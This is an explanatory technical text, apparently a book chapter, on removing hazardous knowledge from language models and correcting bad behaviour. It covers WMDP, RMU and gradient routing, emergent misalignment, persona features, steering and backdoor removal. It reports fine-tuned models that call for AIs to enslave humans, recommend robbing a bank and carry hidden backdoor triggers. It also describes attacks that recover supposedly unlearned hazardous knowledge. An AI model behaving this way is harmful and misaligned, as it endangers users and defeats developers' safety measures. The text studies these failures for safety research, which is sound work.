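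By default, a question activates features for being unable to answer. Features for a known name or a known answer suppress them. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the known-name features are active and the model answers basketball. For Michael Batkin, an invented name, nothing suppresses the refusal, and the model replies that it doesn't know. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess. This mechanism loosely resembles the negative witnesses in the sixteen-neuron network, where a complete pair of inputs silences a neuron that pushes the output toward "no".

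The same thing can happen without interference from researchers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image classification that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't recall a suitable paper.

In the Karpathy example, the known-name features responded correctly to a familiar name. The error came from using familiarity as evidence that the model knew the particular fact. That usually works, since a model tends to know more about people whose names appear often in its training data. If it knew the answer to 90% of questions about familiar people, suppressing the refusal would be right nine times in ten and could lead to a made-up answer the tenth time. Like the probes that detected obedience rather than truth, the circuit relies on a correlation.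 Attributing the error to superposition would require evidence that unrelated features had raised the known-name reading, which this example doesn't provide.

Switching off the known-name features would prevent the model from making up answers in this way, but it would also make the model refuse to say what sport Michael Jordan plays. A more precise correction would need a signal for whether the model can recall the fact in question, and would use that signal instead of the name's familiarity to determine when to suppress the refusal.

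## Removing hazardous knowledge from language models

A developer may want a model to lose all its knowledge of a dangerous subject, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. Training the model to refuse questions about the subject leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a user who gets past the refusal can still reach it. Unlearning means changing a trained network so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge or skill. Removing a whole subject is a much larger job than editing one fact about the Eiffel Tower, and even the small logical networks often relearned a single erased rule.

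### A test for dangerous knowledge

Much of the work on this problem uses a benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and a smaller set on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

The test is a proxy because a public list of dangerous questions would help attackers. Experts instead wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous kind, is closely related to it or is one component of it. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a fair substitute for the withheld ones.

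An unlearning method should bring the WMDP score down to about 25% and leave other scores unchanged. Li and colleagues took those other scores from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversation out of 10. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

They also reasoned that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. Much of the later dispute is about whether that inference is sound.

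### How RMU disturbs hazardous text

Li and colleagues' own method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a model, meaning that it trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It doesn't look for the place where a fact is stored. It picks one fairly early layer and a random direction **u** of length 1, which stays the same throughout. It then trains the model to reduce the sum of two errors:

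forget error = average of |**h** − *c***u**|² over the tokens of hazardous text

retain error = average of |**h** − **h**₀|² over the tokens of ordinary text

Here **h** is the layer's current activation vector for a token, **h**₀ is the vector the original model produced for it, and *c* sets how far the activations for hazardous text have to move. The coefficient α multiplies the retain error and sets how much the method protects ordinary text.

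In two dimensions, suppose **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token in a text about anthrax that starts at (1, 2) has a forget error of 25 + 36 = 61, and a token about smallpox that starts at (2, 0) has a forget error of 16 + 64 = 80. Training moves both towards (6, 8). Once they reach it, the later layers receive the same large vector for both, which no longer distinguishes anthrax from smallpox. An ordinary token starts with a retain error of zero, so any movement adds to the total error.

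The hazardous text came from biology papers and from security documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. RMU did not train on the test questions. It changed the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, which saves memory. The table gives the scores before and after RMU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP security | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% to 31.2% | 44.0% to 28.2% | 58.1% to 57.1% | 7.33 to 7.10 |
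| Yi-34B | 75.3% to 30.7% | 49.7% to 29.0% | 72.6% to 70.6% | 7.65 to 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% to 34.0% | 52.0% to 30.8% | 68.2% to 67.1% | 8.30 to 8.17 |

RMU removed between 79% and 89% of each WMDP score's margin above chance. Three earlier methods did far worse on Zephyr-7B. One of them, LLMU, lowered the biology score by only about 4 points and reduced the conversation score to 1.00. At the time, RMU looked like a clear counterexample to the claim that nobody can remove one thing from a network without damaging the rest.

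### The cost to neighbouring subjects

RMU preserved performance in college biology and college computer science, but scores fell steeply in virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to what it was removing. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the method had removed introductory knowledge that it should have kept. This damage has little effect on the average MMLU score because the test covers 57 subjects. If two subjects each fell by 30 points and nothing else changed, an equally weighted average would drop by about 1 point, which is how much Zephyr's MMLU score fell.

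Overlap between hazardous and harmless biology could cause this, but so could a poor choice of ordinary text. Suppose the distance that RMU moves a text is a weighted sum of two features, "virus" and "making a pathogen more dangerous". Hazardous papers have both features at strength 1 and need a shift of 1, while ordinary text has neither. The smallest weights that produce these shifts are 0.5 and 0.5. A virology textbook, which has only the first feature, then gets a shift of 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would move the hazardous papers just as far and leave the textbook alone, but both pairs of weights fit the training data equally well.

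To protect harmless knowledge, such as the contents of virology textbooks, Li and colleagues collected related text in both subjects and had RMU keep the model's activations on it steady. RMU worked better when they used general Wikipedia articles instead, because text close to the hazardous subject made the model relearn what it was supposed to lose. This is some evidence that hazardous and harmless knowledge really do overlap, at least for this method. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also attributes the problem to the method. It argues that RMU and similar methods disturb activations without regard to which features they affect, even though different kinds of knowledge occupy overlapping parts of the activation space.

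### Removal through sparse autoencoder features

With a sparse autoencoder, an engineer can find features that are active on hazardous text and clamp them, which means forcing them to a fixed value while the model runs. Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that clamping a single biology feature could suppress the answers to some WMDP questions with little effect outside biology. When they clamped many features to cover more topics, the side effects were at least as large as RMU's.

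They also found that setting a feature to zero didn't work and that they had to push it to a negative value. If the feature had carried the knowledge, removing it should have been enough. A negative value adds something to the activations that the model never produces by itself, so the method may work for much the same reason as RMU, by disrupting the model's later computation.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) made the intervention conditional, so that it alters harmless text less often. It measured forgetting on the WMDP biology questions and retention on a subset of MMLU. The paper reported fewer side effects than Farrell and colleagues had, and argued that clamping is easier to understand than RMU, whose weight changes people can't interpret. But autoencoders with largely random directions did about as well as trained ones in tests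 of editing, which makes this advantage smaller than it sounds. Clamping also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can protect a model that a company runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights anyone can download.

### Was the knowledge gone?

Li and colleagues checked whether RMU had only hidden the knowledge. They trained linear probes on the unlearned models' activations at every layer to pick the right answers to WMDP questions, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated attack, which got the original Yi-34B to answer a hazardous question in fewer than 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. They concluded that RMU had done more than mask the information.

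Both tests ran the model with the disturbance in place, which weakens this conclusion. If the later layers receive a scrambled vector, they never compute the answer, so a probe can't find it, even though the weights could still contain everything needed to compute it. In a 32-layer model, RMU leaves 29 layers unchanged. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) found that the method works mostly by flooding the residual stream with "junk" when the text is hazardous. Without the junk, the model became mostly coherent again on such text and regained a significant part, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. So RMU had removed or damaged something, but less than the scores implied.

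Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. A simulated attacker received some of the facts the model was supposed to have lost and used them to try to recover others. The two groups of facts were unrelated, so nobody could infer the second from the first. One set of questions asked for the years of major events, and another drew the two groups from different exam subjects. Apart from lucky guesses, right answers to the test questions therefore had to come from the model's weights.

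For a third set, they used WMDP but left out questions about the same fact and questions that test a skill. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, which summarises the results, explains that such questions could leak information between the groups. For example, a model that has become better at reading code might answer a new question about code without remembering anything.

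Accuracy on the test facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, and no technique that Deeb and Roger tried removed a significant share of the information. The 88% figure somewhat overstates how much came back, because it includes correct guesses. A model that scored 60% on four-choice questions before unlearning, for example, would return to about 53%. Guessing alone scores 25%, so the attacker would still have recovered 28 of the 35 points above chance, or about 80%.

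Deeb and Roger also found that facts from a model's original training were easier to recover than facts researchers had added by fine-tuning shortly before trying to remove them. Tests on recently added facts are convenient because the experimenter controls the facts, but they can make an unlearning method look more thorough than it is.

### Two ways of hiding an answer

Newer methods have mostly not solved the problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the text behind WMDP's security questions. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

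*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes two tests that Shone and Dunlap used to score 23 unlearned models. In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the models scored close to 25%. The second test drops the letters and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. On this test, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

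A model can therefore score low on the lettered test and still know most of the answers. The second test is also imperfect, because the wording of a correct answer can make it more probable even to a model that never learned the fact. Testing a similar model trained without the security text would show how many answers can be guessed. The other nine models didn't reach the halfway mark, but that alone doesn't establish that they had lost the knowledge.

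Shone and Dunlap found that two mechanisms hide the knowledge. In one, text about computer security acts like a trigger that disrupts the model's internal calculations. The methods that looked most successful on the lettered test work this way. An objective like RMU's strongly favors such a trigger, because it rewards disruption on one kind of text and stability on every other kind, without requiring the model to lose any facts. When the researchers reversed part of the disruption for two of these methods, the share of correct answers ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

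In the other mechanism, the answer still seems to form in the middle layers, but the model suppresses it just before the output. Four methods work this way, including gradient ascent and TAR, which simulates an attacker during training to make the model resist one. These methods strengthened neurons that were already active on all text, by 3 to 50 times in most cases and by hundreds of times for TAR. For gradient ascent, late suppression also follows from the objective, because blocking the answer just before the output is enough to increase the error.

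In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap changed the neurons that help a model recall that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Borges, another famous Latin American writer. This answer was wrong but sensible, whereas a model produces gibberish after RMU. According to 凤凰网, erasing the fact meant changing 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested.

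Facts in a real model almost certainly share many of their neurons. The security part of WMDP has 1,987 questions, and the models had about 460,000 neurons each. If every question depended on a different fact, and each fact had 273 neurons to itself, the facts would need about 540,000 neurons, more than the whole model has. At 44 neurons per fact, they would need about 87,000, almost a fifth of the model, for one narrow subject. This comparison is rough because the 18 facts weren't about security.

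Researchers have found similar results with ordinary facts. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information, but the models could still produce some of it when researchers changed the questions and prompts. The highest recovery rate for supposedly forgotten facts was 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), which attributes the work to researchers from Microsoft and UMass.

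More precisely targeted updates may help. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) argues that methods which rely on gradients alone only deactivate an unwanted capability, because they target representations that are too general. Its method identifies directions common to a great deal of text and ignores them when calculating the update. In the virology textbook example, it would discard the "virus" feature first, so that the whole change falls on "making a pathogen more dangerous". The paper reports that this method damaged general performance less than earlier ones and was harder to reverse. If its argument is right, updating general features causes both failures, since it harms performance on neighbouring subjects and leaves the specific facts in place.

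### Keeping the knowledge out

Some researchers try to prevent a model from learning hazardous knowledge in the first place, so that none remains hidden in it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. WMDP includes about 20,000 papers that contain its proxy for hazardous biology and about 60,000 on general biology, which gave the researchers examples of both kinds of text they wanted to separate.

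The filtered models did poorly on the WMDP biology questions, with no visible loss in unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models treated with the best post-training methods. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. Filtering didn't stop a model from using hazardous information in the prompt, because that requires reading and reasoning rather than memory.

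The larger drawback of filtering is inflexibility. A developer who wanted to give a vetted vaccine laboratory a model with full knowledge of virology would need a second training run. Offering every combination of four sensitive subjects would require training sixteen models.

Gradient routing avoids this problem by controlling where a model stores what it learns. Cloud and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Gradient Routing*. During training, the program calculates how each weight should change, then cancels some of the changes depending on what the text is about. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a recent version developed with AE Studio. GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. The model learns from general text in the usual way. When the text is about virology, the model can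 use its general knowledge to make predictions, but training changes only the virology module. After training, the developer can delete the module or keep it.

A model with two weights shows why this works. Suppose the output for a certain virology text is the sum of a general weight and a module weight, which start at 1 and 0, and the right output is 3. Ordinary gradient descent changes both weights equally, to 2 and 1. Deleting the module would then leave an output of 2, so half of what the model had learned would remain in the general weight. With routing, only the module weight changes, from 0 to 2, so deleting the module returns the output to 1.

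Routing can also work when some labels are wrong. Suppose a second text contains the same virology but isn't labelled as virology. The routed model, with its module switched on, already outputs 3, so there is no error to correct and the general weight doesn't change. A model trained on filtered data would still output 1, so training on the unlabelled text would store the virology in its general weight. In December 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering*, by Shilov and colleagues at Anthropic, tested a version of routing called selective gradient masking. They removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and one of two languages from a model trained on bilingual stories. When some labels were wrong, their method gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than filtering did. An attacker also needed seven times as many training steps to restore the knowledge as after RMU.

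Anthropic first tested GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic, where deleting a topic's module gave almost the same performance as training a separate model without that topic. It then trained a larger model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as filtering the topic out of the training data, and general performance didn't suffer. The deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore as in a filtered model, whereas a small amount of fine-tuning undid an unlearning method applied after training. GRAM matched filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between having a module and lacking it widened as the models grew.

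These results are preliminary. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task. Developers also have to choose the subjects and label the text before training, so routing doesn't help with a hazard they notice only afterwards.

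### Skills that don't depend on the removed text

Filtering and routing both assume that a dangerous ability comes mainly from text about the dangerous subject, which is doubtful for hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its new model. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

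The new model gained 57.5 points over the old one with the text that Moonshot took out and 48 points without it, so more than four fifths of the improvement didn't depend on that text. The most likely source of that improvement is general skill. Someone who can read unfamiliar code closely and work patiently through a long problem can find a security flaw without having studied attacks, and the same is probably true of a model. The filter may also have missed a lot of relevant text, or the test may have been too easy to show the full loss. Removing the text did double the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter more on harder targets.

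Virology may be different because much of it consists of particular facts and laboratory protocols, which a model can't easily infer. Anthropic raises the same problem as an open question about both filtering and GRAM, since some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

Comparison with a model trained on filtered data can help distinguish such entanglement from a bad unlearning method. Suppose an ordinary model scores 64% on a set of hazardous questions, where guessing would score 25%. An unlearned version scores 27% at first but 57% after an attack recovers the suppressed knowledge. A similar model trained without the hazardous text scores 35% even under attack. The 10 points between 25% and 35% rest on general ability, so removing hazardous text would not eliminate them. The knowledge behind the 22 points between 35% and 57% was removable,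 but the unlearning method left it in the weights and removed only the knowledge behthe 7 points between 57% and 64%.

By this standard, the hidden answers in the 2024 and 2026 tests are mainly a failure of method. Filtered and routed models resist recovery far better, so storing many subjects in one network doesn't force hazardous facts to survive. The training objectives rewarded wrong answers or disordered activations, and the networks learned to produce those. Sharing makes facts harder to remove after training, because a fact's neurons also serve other facts, but it doesn't explain why an answer should remain intact behind a block at the output. Kimi's remaining hacking score is more likely to come from sharing, though of useful skills rather than overlapping directions. Separating the model's features perfectly wouldn't help if it uses the same features to find a flaw whether it is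 repairing or exploiting it.

It is harder to tell whether RMU damaged introductory virology because of a flaw in the method or because introductory and hazardous knowledge share parts of the model. RMU was given no virology text on which to preserve the model's behavior, which suggests a flaw in the method. But adding such text brought back the hazardous knowledge, as would be expected if the two kinds of knowledge overlap. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they learned from the hazardous papers would settle the question. If both do equally well on an introductory virology exam, the damage was avoidable. GRAM did not harm general performance, which is mildly encouraging, but RMU's general scores also looked fine until Li and colleagues examined them subject by subject.

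## Correcting bad behaviour in language models

A model can contain information about how to do something harmful without ever doing it, so developers often want to change its behaviour without removing that information. If many behaviours depend on the same features, training a model to stop one behaviour could change others too. The clearest evidence that behaviours are linked in this way comes from experiments in which researchers trained models on one bad behaviour and unexpectedly produced several.

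### Insecure code and harmful answers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The researchers then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, here meaning malicious or harmful. In some, the model wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

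Two controls did not produce this effect. One used fine-tuning on secure code, and the other used fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested, for example to teach a class on computer security. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which seems to depend on the assistant in the examples harming people who trusted it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open model for programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

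Researchers at OpenAI soon found that training on wrong answers in subjects other than code can also make a model misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any set of wrong answers, but not after training on correct ones. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

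Wang and colleagues got similar results with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in one subject made it misaligned in others. A score gives a model far less information than a written answer it can copy, so they suspected that training was drawing on something the model already had.

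The effect also appears in smaller open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked eight questions 30 times each. Another model graded between 17% and 35% of the answers as misaligned, compared with at most one answer in 240 after training on good advice in the same subject. The harmful advice also produced more incoherent answers than the good advice in all twelve comparisons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, 18% of answers were incoherent after the harmful security advice and 2% after the good advice.

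### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning to find out what the bad behaviours had in common. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on text from the model's original training. They ran both versions of the model on 44 test prompts, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the original model with each one. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

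The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play. Its rise in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

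A model may learn many characters during its original training, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can then reduce its training error by strengthening a character who would give such advice. That character would also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why the change spreads to subjects the training examples never covered.

A model with three numbers shows how this could work. Suppose its tendency to write insecure code is the sum of a code number and a persona number, and its tendency to give bad health advice is the sum of a health number and the same persona number. All three numbers start at 0. If gradient descent raises the first tendency to 1, it does so by raising the code and persona numbers to 0.5 each. The tendency to give bad health advice is then also 0.5, although no training example was about health.

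The persona feature explains only part of the misbehaviour. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase them. Different sets of bad advice also produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of those mixtures exactly. The features' directions overlap more than those of random features, but the features are still distinct.

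Because sparse autoencoders with largely random directions can score well on standard tests, these results need a comparison with other features. Vetter and colleagues made one in three of their models by steering with 50 features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. The average best rate of misaligned answers was 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for features chosen because their descriptions suggested bad behaviour. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, active on requests for an "evil" assistant, raised the rate to 62%, above the 35% that fine-tuning had produced. But only about a fifth of the chosen features had a clear effect, and how much fine-tuning had changed a feature didn't predict how well it worked for steering.

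### Where the persona comes from

These features were already present in models that had not yet learned the bad advice, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthens existing features instead of creating new ones. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had deliberately given hidden triggers, emergent misalignment and other odd behaviours. They similarly concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during pretraining, the original training on a large body of text.

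Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features. They found many stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic commentary. They then tested whether such documents could make a model misaligned. When they tidied the human-written text and used it as the assistant's answers, at most 4.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and just under 10% were incoherent. The same procedure with random documents produced 4.0% misaligned answers.

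Both the subject and the form of the documents therefore mattered. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the role of assistant. On this view, the model learns about villains from web pages about them, and it learns how the assistant behaves from exchanges in which the assistant acts like a villain. The experiment can't establish that these documents created the features, because the models' real training data isn't public and the researchers had to search a substitute.

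Another explanation is that features overlap, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. According to Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning data was more likely to cause emergent misalignment when its features lay close to toxic ones. The two explanations are compatible, since a network may put features close together because the same characters display them.

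The changes researchers report after training a model on insecure code are mostly malicious or reckless, which fits a shared character better than an overlap that only saves room. If the overlap only saved room, the training should also change arbitrary behaviours, such as how often the model mentions gardening. But the researchers' graders looked for misaligned and incoherent answers, so they would not have counted a harmless change in an unrelated habit.

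### Restoring good behaviour

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the misalignment with very little training. They took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, because of a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned.

By the end of training, though, the model that had learned from secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one that had learned from health advice. We can see from the three numbers why this might happen. After the bad training, the code and persona numbers are both 0.5, so the code tendency, which is their sum, is 1. Training on secure code lowers this sum to 0 and returns both numbers to 0. Training on good health advice lowers the sum of the health and persona numbers from 0.5 to 0,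 which makes them −0.25 and 0.25. The code number stays at 0.5, so the code tendency only falls to 0.75.

On a broader set of tests, all the misbehaviours became rarer, but some hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Even a corrected model that scores zero on the main misalignment measure might still have a weaker version of the toxic persona. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, although the misalignment score was still zero. Visible misbehaviour didn't appear until 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were incorrect.

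This case is also easier than most that developers face. The researchers knew which behaviour was wrong and had a set of prompts that reliably produced it. The fine-tuning had been short and narrow, so its effect on the activations was easy to find. Wang and colleagues warn that such a small intervention may not correct other kinds of misbehaviour.

### The side effects of steering

Steering avoids retraining, but it changes the activations on every input it is applied to. In an early test, *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic adjusted 29 features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate steering changed some bias scores with little effect on general tests, but stronger steering reduced the model's general ability. A feature for neutrality reduced several kinds of bias at once. However, a feature's label did not reliably predict what steering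 with it would do. For example, a feature for awareness of gender bias also changed the model's bias about age.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared steering a model while it runs with steering it during fine-tuning. They had models answer questions with instructions to display a trait, such as malice or flattery, and then with instructions to avoid it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction for the trait. Subtracting this direction from a fine-tuned model's activations while it ran reduced the trait, but could also lower the model's score on MMLU, the exam questions researchers had used to measure how much unlearning harmed a model's other abilities.

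Adding the direction during fine-tuning usually preserved the MMLU score better. We can see from the three numbers why adding malice helps prevent it. If the trainer supplies a persona value of 1 from outside, the model already produces the insecure code in the training examples, so there is no error to correct and the model's own numbers stay at 0. When the trainer later removes the added value, the persona disappears too. The model can still learn anything useful in the training data that the persona doesn't predict, because it still produces an error.

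A developer can also strengthen a good feature instead of weakening a bad one. Vetter and colleagues looked for features that harmful medical advice had suppressed and strengthened them in the misaligned models.

| Model | Feature strengthened | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Describing itself as an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
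| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

These are large improvements, and in most cases they carried over to models trained on other kinds of bad advice, although the security models were harder to correct. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that had caused the most misalignment didn't reliably correct the fine-tuned models across subjects, which shows that a feature can cause a behaviour without being a reliable way to suppress it. Steering also didn't change the models' incoherence.

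To measure how much misalignment a feature could cause, Wang's group and Vetter's group each chose the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. That limit is reasonable for an experiment about causes, but 10% would be a high rate of incoherent answers in a product. Only about 1% to 2% of Gemma 3's answers were incoherent after training on good advice, so a method can stay within the limit and still make incoherent answers several times as common.

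Some behaviours lie mostly along one direction, and researchers can change them with little measured loss elsewhere. Backdoors seem to be harder to change. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers were worried about modified copies of open models, which individuals upload and other people download in large numbers.

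Anthropic had shown that simple probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction from the same six questions that Anthropic had used for its probes, but it worked no better than random directions. No single steering setting switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. As with the truth probes, a direction may help to detect a behaviour even if steering along it has little effect on that behaviour. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model won't know the trigger.

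Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. One reason may be that small errors accumulate in longer text. Suppose steering independently gives each token a 1% chance of being seriously wrong. A one-letter answer is then wrong an extra 1% of the time, while a 200-token answer contains at least one serious error 87% of the time. Many claims that steering is harmless are based on scores from tests like MMLU, including those reported in *Persona Vectors*, so they may understate the damage.

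The effects of steering also depend on its strength in ways that are hard to predict. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a language model do a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

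Ordinary ReLU neurons are enough to produce the first effect. Let *x* be the strength of the steering and consider

ReLU(*x* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 2) + ReLU(*x* − 3)

This sum is 1 at a strength of 2 and falls to 0 at strengths of 3 or more. Replacing 1, 2 and 3 with 4, 5 and 6 gives a sum that is 1 at a strength of 5 and 0 at a strength of 2. If the first sum controls one task and the second controls another, the same direction does different things at different strengths. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave like this, so the result doesn't show how often it happens by accident. But a model that passes a safety test at one strength may still fail at another, and two corrections that were tested separately also need to be tested together.

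### Does interference explain lost abilities?

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at things it could do before, just as training on new material did in small networks. The usual explanation is that the new training data shifts the model's predictions away from those suited to general text. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) offers a more detailed explanation based on superposition.

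Their argument starts from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where the expected error is a weighted sum:

expected error = Σₚ (share of inputs with exactly *p* features on) × (average error on those inputs)

If each of *k* features is on with probability *q*, independently of the others, the share of inputs with exactly *p* on is the binomial probability C(*k*, *p*) *q*ᵖ(1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻ᵖ. General text covers so many subjects that any particular feature is rarely on. If 100 features are each on in 0.1% of inputs, only about 5% of the inputs with any of them on have two or more on. Most of the error then comes from inputs where only one feature is on. Any positive overlap between feature directions causes interference on those inputs, so training keeps the directions nearly perpendicular.

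Fine-tuning on narrow data makes features occur together more often. If each of 100 features is independently on in 5% of inputs, 97% of the inputs with any of them on have at least two. The model no longer needs separate directions for features that always occur together in the new data. For example, a model fine-tuned only on letters to late-paying customers could merge "invoice" and "overdue" without making an error on those letters. It could then make errors on general text, where most invoices aren't overdue.

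Chen and colleagues link this interference to wrong answers through the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose the overlap between the two features rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The "overdue" reading for a text about an ordinary invoice then also rises from 0.1 to 0.6. If the right token was ahead of a wrong one by 0.4, and the wrong token's score rises by the same 0.5 as the "overdue" reading, the wrong token is now ahead by 0.1, and the model's answer changes even though it still identifies the invoice correctly.

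From this theory they derived a new training objective, AEGIS. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for raising the probability of the right token but doesn't specify how each alternative should change. AEGIS also limits how far the gaps between the right token and the alternatives drift. Across three model families and 14 fine-tuning tasks, it did better than representative existing methods on both the new tasks and general ability. It needed about 1.3 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

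These results are good evidence that AEGIS works but weaker evidence for the theory behind it. Keeping a model's token scores stable should protect its general abilities whether they decline because features merge, features fade or later layers process them incorrectly. A direct test of the theory would track individual features through fine-tuning and check whether the ones that merge account for the answers that change.

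The derivation also depends on strong simplifications. It treats each layer as approximately linear and assumes idealised weights in which every feature has its own row, whereas features in a real model share weights. Hewitt's experiments are also a reason for caution, because they show that common language models process directions in a highly non-linear way.

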